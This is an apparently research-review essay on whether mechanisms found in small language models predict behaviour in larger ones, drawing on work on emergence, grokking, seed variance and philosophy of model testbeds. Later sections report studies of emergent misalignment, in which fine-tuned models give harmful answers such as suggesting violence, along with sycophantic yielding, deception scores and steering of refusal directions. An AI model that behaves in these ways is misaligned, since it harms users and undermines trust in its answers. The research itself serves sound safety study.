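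A model can be a poor predictor of which questions another model will yield on, even when the two are the same size. Huang and Cai compared models with the same base but different post-training. When they predicted which questions the finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3 would yield on, using its own checkpoint from after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a sibling model removed only 19%. If an account of a small model fails to predict where a larger one yields, researchers would need to rule out differences in post-training before attributing the failure to size.

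## Does a sudden jump in ability mean a new mechanism has appeared?

On some tasks, models do no better than guessing at several sizes in a row, and then a larger one does much better. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

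Models needed far more parameters to beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 was still at chance with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without the architectural change they had suggested.

But the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM-62B beat chance while the larger LaMDA (137 billion parameters) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suggest that better training data or differences in architecture may explain this.

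A sudden jump in ability does not by itself show that the larger model has a mechanism the smaller ones lack. Emergence is defined only in terms of a model's outputs, and those can jump for other reasons.

### Ten correct tokens in a row

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

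chance of a correct answer ≈ p^L.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

On a test of 100 questions scored by exact match, the first model would probably get every answer wrong and seem unable to do the task, even though half of its tokens are right. Counting wrong tokens shows progress that can't be seen in the exact-match score.

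Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. As the models grew, exact-match accuracy jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance.

Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy can both hide gradual progress, because both have a threshold. Wei and colleagues had already pointed this out for exact match, but argued that it can't be the whole explanation for sudden jumps, because scores also jump on multiple-choice tasks, where the answer is a single option. Yet if the probability of the right option rises from 48% to 52% on a question with two options, the mark goes from zero to full. The Brier score, here the squared distance between that probability and 1, improves only from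 0.27 to 0.23. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's Brier score improved gradually on tasks where its multiple-choice accuracy jumped. The threshold is still only part of the explanation, since average accuracy jumps only if many questions cross it at about the same model size.

More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks, involved exact match or multiple-choice scoring. With that many tasks, scored in dozens of ways for about ten model families, a few jumps would probably appear by chance.

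### What a smooth score leaves open

The ten-token example shows that a score can jump without any sudden change in the model, but the mechanism could still have changed. Schaeffer and colleagues present their explanation as an alternative to "fundamental changes in models with scale", but they measured only outputs. Their formula gives the same scores whatever causes p to rise from 0.5 to 0.99.

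A small model might recall sums it has seen, while a large one works through the digits and carries. If mid-sized models used each method on some sums, accuracy per token could rise smoothly even though the largest model had a method that the smallest lacked. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule this out, since they say only that some claimed emergent abilities are artefacts.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls emergence metric-induced if a threshold in the scoring creates the jump, and mechanistic if the large model's mechanism differs in kind from the small model's. It recommends replacing exact-match scoring with a continuous score, varying the prompts, and looking for internal measures that change before the score does.

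### A circuit that forms before the jump

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found internal measures of this kind in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers and soon got them all right, but it did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

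The finished network represents numbers as angles, so it can add them by rotating around a circle. For each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different values of k, called frequencies, and adds up the results. If c is right, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1. For a wrong answer they partly cancel. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its loss rose sharply. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%.

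This gave them two ways to follow the circuit through training. One was to keep only the five frequencies, which measures how well the circuit does alone. The other was to remove them and test the network on its training pairs, which measures how much it has memorised. Training went through three phases:

1. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs.
2. From 1,400 to 9,400 epochs, it came to depend less on memory and more on the circuit. Its loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the test pairs.
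3. From 9,400 to 14,000 epochs, the memorised solution disappeared and test accuracy jumped. Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that favours small weights, drove this cleanup.

The mechanism therefore changed over about 8,000 epochs with almost no visible effect on the outputs. Someone who looked only at test accuracy would have concluded that the network learned to add around epoch 10,000, but the circuit had already formed by then.

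This change happened during training in a network of fixed size, so it can't show what happens as models grow. The jump also depended on the training setup. With enough training data, accuracy on the training and test pairs rose together, and without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to generalise. The researchers also couldn't have used their measures to predict the jump, because they needed the finished network to identify which five frequencies mattered.

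### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks that all do a task well can also use different mechanisms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer networks on addition modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm, which adds angles as described above. Networks whose attention was held constant used another method, the pizza algorithm.

The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both make 4. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite. Both midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8, so identifying that line gives the answer. The method fails for numbers that face each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is on every such line. A network using this method is therefore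 less confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite, and combines several circles to compensate. A formula based on the pizza algorithm accounted for 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply between two algorithms. Width is one part of model size, so making a model larger can change its mechanism without producing a new ability that would reveal the change.

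Whether a change counts as a new mechanism depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the clock and the pizza as two versions of one abstract algorithm. That description explains why networks using either version can add, but a researcher would need to know which version a network uses to predict the sums on which its confidence is lowest.

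### One training run per size

Most charts of emergent abilities show one model at each size. A model's random seed sets its initial parameter values and the order of its training data, and a different seed can lead to a very different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

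To see how this affects a chart, suppose a successful run scores 95%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success at four model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

- The average of many runs rises smoothly: 23%, 41%, 59%, 77%.
- The most common score jumps: 5%, 5%, 95%, 95%.
- A researcher who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which could come at any of the three steps. There is a 39% chance that a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

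So training one model per size gives only weak evidence that an ability appears suddenly, and even weaker evidence about the size at which it appears. Zhao and colleagues did find a real threshold, since no run with fewer than three layers succeeded. But that threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a chart with one run per size would probably overstate the minimum size.

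The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so the scoring didn't cause it. A single run can therefore improve abruptly even though the average across runs improves smoothly.

Random variation may also explain some U-shaped trends like those in the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks. When small transformers learned to count from one number to another, their average accuracy fell and then rose as they became wider. The successful runs improved throughout, so the average fell because runs became less likely to succeed.

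Training language models hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each model 80 times. One-tenth of the new training data came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero, and the rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher. The two groups of runs in the smaller model seem to differ mostly in whether they relearned the answer format. Resetting only these layers probably doesn't reproduce all the variation between full training runs.

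Models of the same size can also learn different rules when trained from different random seeds. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Most six-layer models followed the correct rule on every test sentence, but a few followed the other one every time. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. The test measured only outputs, but models that follow different rules this consistently probably use different mechanisms. Comparing one three-layer model with one six-layer model could therefore suggest that adding layers makes grammar better or worse,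 depending on the six-layer model's seed.

Researchers still often rely on single runs because each run takes so much compute. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports mostly single runs, since its main 3-billion-parameter experiments alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. In one setting, the researchers used three seeds to compare their training method with ordinary training. Most of the benefits held up, but the effect on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

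### Inside the models at the moment of the jump

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what differs inside successful and failed runs, which Zhao and colleagues did not do. The researchers used Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. The tasks included repeating a sequence and the John-and-Mary task. In each run, they looked for the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct.

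Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the sequence. All the 160- and 410-million-parameter models did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the right token rose abruptly from one checkpoint to the next, so a threshold in the scoring can't explain the jump. (The checkpoints are mostly a thousand training steps apart, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.)

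To find the cause, the researchers ran the same prompt through the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. They copied attention patterns, which determine which positions each head reads, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. In the repetition task, two of these heads had learned the two steps of an induction mechanism. The earlier model could already use the information once its heads attended to the right positions. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, so copying their patterns might help less on other prompts.

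Here the jump did come with a new part in the mechanism, but some small models learned it too, later and less reliably. If training stops before most small models have learned the pattern, comparing the finished models will make the ability seem to require a certain size. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models learn sooner because each additional head is another chance to find the right pattern. In their experiments on artificial tasks, adding heads sped up learning. They did not test models above a billion parameters or more complex abilities.

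A sudden change can come at a predictable time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads form, based on the batch size and the length of the training texts. In each of the six setups repeated with three random seeds, the timing varied by at most about 16%.

### Four combinations of behaviour and mechanism

Behaviour can therefore change smoothly or abruptly whether or not the mechanism changes. In the table below, a mechanism counts as changed if a part was added or replaced, and as unchanged if the same kinds of parts only moved or became stronger or weaker.

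| | Mechanism unchanged | Mechanism changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth behaviour** | Flipped labels in Qwen3: preference for the demonstrated labels grew gradually as the balance between similar parts shifted | Modular addition: networks switched between the clock and pizza algorithms while still doing the task |
| **Abrupt behaviour** | GPT-3 arithmetic scored by exact match (possible, but nobody has compared the models' mechanisms) | Repetition in Pythia: the ability appeared when heads learned new attention patterns |

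The evidence for an abrupt jump with an unchanged mechanism is the weakest of the four. To confirm one, researchers would have to find the same circuit in models on both sides of a jump. The apparent transition in factual recall between two sizes of Qwen2.5 might be an example, since the ablation evidence for it doesn't show that the two models retrieve facts differently.

The examples of a changed mechanism have a different weakness, because neither compares fully trained language models of different sizes. The Pythia result compares checkpoints within a training run, and the modular-addition result comes from one-layer networks that differed in attention as well as width. The debate began with jumps in much larger models, and neither result shows which of those jumps reflect a new mechanism.

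## What does understanding a small model justify expecting of a large one?

When researchers can't easily study the model they care about, they study a testbed, a small or artificial system that is supposed to tell them about another one. The other one is the target model. Taking the testbed apart is more work than recording its outputs, but many researchers think that knowing the process gives them better grounds for a prediction. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

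1. The testbed shows the behaviour.
2. Mechanism M produces the behaviour in the testbed.
3. M also produces the behaviour in the target.
4. Therefore, a remedy that works on M in the testbed will work in the target.

When Liu and colleagues disabled 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, it stopped giving in when users objected. If neurons of the same kind were responsible in a larger model, disabling them should stop that model from giving in too. But Qwen3-4B still sometimes gave in after the researchers disabled 50.

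This result doesn't affect the first two premises. The smaller model does give in, and its 20 neurons do contribute to that. Only the premise that the target shares the mechanism is in doubt, and the same is true of the other cases in which the mechanism seems to change with size. For example, disabling induction heads lowers the accuracy of the 70-million-parameter Pythia on tasks taught by demonstrations, whatever those heads do in models above a billion parameters. (Testbeds can fail at the first premise too, as the smallest PaLM model may have done on the logic task where the answer was always "Yes".)

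Reweighting makes the premise harder to judge. The smallest and largest Qwen3 models that Gao and Gao compared seem to have the same kinds of parts, but they respond differently to flipped labels. If M is just a list of parts, the target shares M and the prediction still fails, so M must also include the parts' relative strengths.

### Adequate for a purpose

How closely a testbed has to match its target depends on what researchers want to learn from it. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, defends this view for scientific models in general, including climate simulations and laboratory mice. Scientists usually know that some of a model's assumptions are false, so there is little point in testing whether the model is true. Parker proposes testing whether it is adequate for a purpose, and defines this in two ways:

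- A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose.

If a remedy developed on one small language model works on one large model, the small model was an adequate testbed in that instance. A company that wants to rely on small-model tests in future needs them to be adequate for that type of use in general. One success is weak evidence of this, because even a climate model that usually gives wrong answers can sometimes give a correct one.

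Parker argues that a model's adequacy also depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on how closely the model resembles its target. A very accurate set of equations can be too complicated for anyone to draw an explanation from, and leaving something out can make a model more useful. Attention-only transformers are less like real language models than ordinary small transformers are, but they made it easier to isolate induction heads. An omission that helps with one purpose can still make a model useless for another. A climate model without ocean dynamics can't be used to predict how those dynamics will change, just as a one-layer transformer can't be used to study how ordinary induction heads form.

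The most direct way to test whether a model is adequate for a purpose is to use it for that purpose many times and see how often it succeeds. This isn't always possible. Parker gives the example of a simulation of how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Scientists need to know whether it works before an accident happens, so they might check it against the spread of other materials in other places. If the terrain around the reactor is more complex than in those places, good results there only weakly support using the simulation for the reactor. Safety researchers have a similar problem when they want to know whether a remedy will work before a dangerous model exists.

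### The extrapolator's circle

Showing that the target shares the mechanism requires evidence from the target. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the resulting problem the extrapolator's circle. Researchers use a testbed because they can't learn enough from the target directly. To justify the extrapolation, they have to show that the target is similar in the ways that matter. But that may require knowing how the target produces the behaviour, which is what they were using the testbed to find out.

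One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that the less researchers know about the two systems, the fewer differences they will be aware of, so extrapolation will seem most justified where they know least.

Steel's preferred solution is comparative process tracing, in which researchers compare the testbed and the target only at the stages where an important difference is likely. His main example is aflatoxins, toxins that cause cancer in rats but did not appear to in mice. People exposed to them also have a higher risk of cancer, but that correlation doesn't prove that aflatoxins are the cause, and deliberately exposing people would be unethical. So researchers needed to know whether humans respond more like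 rats or mice.

They compared how the three species break the toxins down. The first phase was similar in all three, and even faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the result very effectively, while rats and humans did not. This made the rat the better testbed, and the researchers did not have to trace the whole path from exposure to cancer in humans. (Even "the mouse" may be too broad a category, since other studies report that aflatoxins cause cancer in infant mice.)

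The comparison also suggested that the rat results may underestimate the effect in humans, because the toxins left more of a certain kind of DNA damage in human cells than in rats. Trott cautions that some of this difference could be because the human cells were in a dish while the rats were alive.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares this method with three others, including arguing from evolutionary relatedness. It concludes that an extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. For language models, the closest equivalent to relatedness is belonging to the same family. Two Pythia models are more likely to share a circuit than a Pythia model and a Qwen model are, but intervening in both models gives better evidence of a shared circuit than knowing they belong to the same family.

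The circle is less of a problem for language models than for people, because researchers can intervene in any model whose weights they have. Repeating the whole search in a very large model is often impractical, though. In the cases so far, larger models often had the same kinds of parts as small ones, but in different positions and with different relative strengths, so measuring the strengths is probably a better first check than mapping the circuit again. This check requires the weights, so only the developer can run it on a closed model, and nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet.

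Even if the mechanism is shared, a remedy can fail because it changes the system. Steel's example is an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, even villagers who depended on wage labour were better off. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented machines and hired fewer workers. Someone who understood the village economy perfectly before the project could still have failed to predict this. Similarly, training a model to stop a behaviour might lead it to produce the behaviour another way, and disabling an attention head might cause a backup head to take over.

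### What has to correspond

Comparing mechanisms also requires deciding what counts as the same one. Trott gives an example of a claim for each of the five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. On Parker's view, we can ask what each would be useful for. The table applies them to induction heads:

| Correspondence | Example of a claim | What a researcher could do with it |
|---|---|---|
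| Function | Both models have heads that find an earlier copy of a token and predict what followed it | Predict what disabling the heads will do |
| Position | The heads are about halfway through the layers | Search fewer layers |
| Development | The heads form after about 2 billion training tokens | Choose which training checkpoints to examine |
| Relations | The heads depend on another head in an earlier layer | Predict which other parts a remedy will affect |
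| Configuration | The heads occupy the same region of weight space | Recognise the heads from the weights |

Most remedies need a match in function, but they can do without some of the others, such as position.

Trott tested two of these correspondences, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token. The models were Pythias with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds at each size. Trott gave them English stories at 16 points in training and measured how much each head attended to the previous token. At every size, heads that attended to it strongly appeared after about a thousand training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve for all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. The remaining differences were systematic. In larger models, the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores.

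Position was much less consistent, especially between sizes. So someone who had studied only the smallest model could have said roughly when to look for these heads in the largest, but not where. Trott measured only what the heads attend to, not the effect of disabling them, so the experiment doesn't establish that they have the same function. The largest model tested is also still small.

### An illustrative calculation

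A made-up example shows how much each premise matters. Let s be the chance that the target shares the mechanism, a the chance that the remedy works if it does, and b the chance that the remedy works if it doesn't. Then

confidence in the remedy = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

Suppose s is 0.6, a is 0.95 and b is 0.3. Confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69. The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time:

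| | s | a | b | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Better understanding of the testbed | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| Better evidence that the mechanism is shared | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.885 |
| A remedy that depends less on the mechanism | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

Even perfect understanding of the testbed would raise confidence only to 0.72. The gain is small partly because the example starts with a testbed researchers already understand well. If a were only 0.5, confidence would be 0.42, and raising a to 0.95 would add 27 points. So studying the testbed helps a lot at first and much less later.

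The third row assumes that the evidence is favourable. Suppose a check on the target will move s to either 0.9 or 0.1. If 0.6 was a reasonable estimate beforehand, the chance of the favourable result is 62.5%. If the result is unfavourable, confidence falls to 0.365. On average, the check doesn't change confidence, but the developer learns whether to use this remedy or look for another.

Some remedies, such as retraining a model on good examples, might work through several different mechanisms. For these remedies, it matters less to know whether the testbed and target share a mechanism.

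### Small models trained to misbehave

Emergent misalignment is a good example here because researchers have studied it in both small and very large models. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues built smaller testbeds in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models became misaligned on other subjects too. A companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reported that fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on different datasets produced misalignment along similar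 directions in the activations, and that removing the direction found in one fine-tuned model reduced misalignment in another.

#### Predicting how badly larger models are affected

The evidence is weakest for this purpose because the trend with size varies between studies. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted only the difference between the two as emergent misalignment. Two open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, showed it both times, and three others showed it once. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. Testing only small models on insecure code would therefore have made the problem look minor.

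*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relation between model size and score in eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Scores range from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model scored 0.57, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 0.31, Qwen3-8B 0.24 and Qwen3-32B 0.20.

These results may be compatible, because the correlation for insecure code comes mainly from models above 200 billion parameters, which Domingues and colleagues did not test. But Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The difference in size range explains this result less easily. Their test prompts may have contributed to it, since they covered harm and safety, which are close to the subject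 of the medical training.

The fine-tuning method can also affect the result. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, as if it were immune. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their method may have had less effect on this model because it changed the attention components in only 16 of the 64 layers (the other 48 use a different design). If so, the low score is due more to the method than to the model's size or values.

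A testbed and a target can also behave differently despite having the same misalignment rate. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on eight questions from the original study. In the median pair, the largest difference on any behaviour was 0.28, about four times what sampling error would produce. The argument from testbed to target assumes that both show the same behaviour, which a single rate isn't enough to establish.

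#### Finding a mechanism

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on the medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each version by how far each moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five in all three versions, which would almost never happen by chance.

They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model:

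| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is causal evidence that the heads matter, but it comes from only nine prompts, and over half of the misalignment remained in the medical version. It also shows only that versions of one 3-billion-parameter model share a mechanism, not that models of different sizes do.

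Even at a fixed size, the mechanism may not carry over to other training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared misalignment directions in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3.1. The directions from medical and financial training had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, while those from medical and insecure-code training had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised that rate to 15.28%.

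All three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of advice, the kind of data for which Li and colleagues also found similar directions. So the shared heads might not appear in a model trained on code. A researcher who tested a remedy on a model trained on advice and then applied it to one trained on code could make things worse, even if the two models had the same architecture and size.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided extrapolating from a small model by studying GPT-4o itself. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, to find features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then tested these features by adding them to the activations or subtracting them. The most effective one seemed to represent a toxic persona. Adding it made the original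 GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar features in four open models, including ones related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering individual features in these models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and could also return misaligned models to near their original rates. This is some evidence that the features function similarly in the open models and GPT-4o, but features with similar labels can still interact differently with the rest of the model.

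Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. Their fine-tuned models were most misaligned on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Telling a model to act evil did not produce this pattern on average, although it did in Olmo. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona. This is a reasonable objection to a complete switch, but a persona feature could still contribute more on some prompts than on others. The steering experiments show that the feature has an effect.

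#### Testing a remedy

Schreiber and Goldstein tried stopping the fine-tuning early, which requires no knowledge of the mechanism. In five of the seven insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, they could avoid it this way while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. These runs included the largest open models, so early stopping was tested on them directly. It never worked this well with medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier in training. The success of early stopping therefore depended on the training data, much as the misalignment directions did.

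Another remedy is to fine-tune the model again on harmless examples. Wang and colleagues found that 200 of them completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code in GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very quick recovery at first, but traced it largely to differences in response length in the training data. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. In Parker's terms, the first experiments were a poor test of whether the remedy lasts, because the harmful and harmless examples also differed in length.

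### In defence of small testbeds

Someone who works on small models could object that the calculation treats understanding the testbed and checking the target as separate activities. In practice, researchers who know the mechanism in the testbed know what to check in the target. Gao and Gao already knew which heads mattered in the base model, so they could test the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B without a new search. Better understanding of the testbed can therefore raise confidence indirectly, by making it easier to find out whether the target shares the mechanism.

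This is a good reason to study small models, but researchers still have to check the large ones. Studying a small model also helps less when the large one has a part that the small one lacks. Researchers who search a large model only for the attention heads they know from a small one may find them and miss a new part that matters more.

Another defence is that ignoring mechanisms doesn't make extrapolation safer, because trends in outputs break too. For instance, PaLM's accuracy at judging bets by their odds fell as the model grew, then recovered at larger sizes. In principle, researchers who understood the mechanism could predict when a trend was about to change. There are few examples so far, and in the modular-addition network, researchers could measure the early signs only in hindsight.

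When the large model already exists, testing its outputs directly is usually better than extrapolating its outputs or mechanisms from a smaller model. Knowing a mechanism can still help researchers choose what to test, such as prompts on which a remedy is likely to fail.

A testbed can be useful without predicting how common a problem will be. One clear case of emergent misalignment in a small model shows that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects, which is enough reason to test other fine-tuned models on questions outside their training subject. Not finding a problem in small models is much weaker evidence that large ones don't have it. Most of the smaller models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code showed no consistent misalignment, but the same kind of training clearly affected the largest ones.

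## How can researchers test whether a mechanism has carried over?

Researchers who understand a mechanism in a small model have four main ways to check whether a larger model shares it. They can repeat the causal analysis, compare the two models' internal representations, apply a tool from one model to the other, or fit a trend to small models and see whether a larger one follows it. All four need some access to the larger model because of the extrapolator's circle, but they differ greatly in the resources they require and the changes they can detect.

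### Repeating the analysis at each size

The most informative test is to run the same interventions on several sizes of one model family, as Gao and Gao did with four Qwen3 models. Researchers have to locate the components again in each model, or they will mistake a mechanism that has moved for one that has disappeared. They should also write down beforehand which results would count against the claim, because almost any result can later be described as the same mechanism with a few adjustments.

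If a mechanism has only moved, different heads play the same roles, with similar effects. If it has been reweighted, the sizes of the effects change. If another process has replaced it, disabling the known kinds of components has little effect on the behaviour. This test is weakest at detecting anything added to the mechanism, although researchers can still measure how much of the behaviour the components they have identified leave unexplained.

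A search can also find components that aren't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions, because the standard analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

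This matters when comparing models of different sizes because a search through more heads will find more by chance. Some of the brakes found in the larger Qwen3 models may be such chance findings. Running the same search on a copy of each model with random weights would show how many heads are found when there is nothing to find.

### Comparing representations

Sun and Toneva propose a way to tell whether two models share an interpretation without writing the interpretation down. They call a model an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes how it does the task. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. Nobody can list every implementation, so the method samples some:

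1. Find each model's circuit for the task.
2. Make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit. These should still do the task in the same way.
3. Compare a model's activations with those of its own variant and those of the other model. Two sets of activations are close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other.
4. Record whether the model's own variant is closer. Do this once from each model's side, and repeat for n rounds.

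If s is the number of times the model's own variant was closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. If the models share an interpretation, a model's own variant should be closer about half the time, so s is about 10 and the score is about 1. If it is closer 12 times, the score is 0.8, and if it is closer all 20 times, the score is 0.

The score separated sorting from counting almost perfectly in the networks that Sun and Toneva had built to check lists of numbers, averaging 0.01 between the two groups and 0.43 between different sorting algorithms. But it was also 0.48 between how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text and how it names parts of speech. A middling score could therefore mean that two algorithms are related, or just that their representations overlap in the usual way.

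The method also depends on finding the right circuit in both models, which is the part of the first test that takes the most effort. If the circuit leaves out a component that matters, altering that component creates a variant that works differently. The method might also miss reweighting. A linear transformation can strengthen one signal and weaken another, so two models could score as equivalent even though they respond differently to flipped labels.

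### Carrying a tool from one model to another

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took directions that worked in one model and tried them in another. Their 11 instruction-tuned models came from five families, had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and formed 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.

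They carried three tools through these maps. Adding the refusal direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests. The correctness direction scores the possible answers to a question, and the sentiment probe classifies reviews. They compared the first two with the target model's own version of the tool:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of own tool − effect of no tool).

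Suppose a model normally refuses no harmless requests, and its own direction makes it refuse 80% of them. A carried direction that makes it refuse 40% has a recovery of 50%. The sentiment column below shows plain accuracy instead of recovery. The models' own probes averaged 89.5% accuracy.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness (ARC) | Correctness (TruthfulQA) | Sentiment accuracy |
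|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
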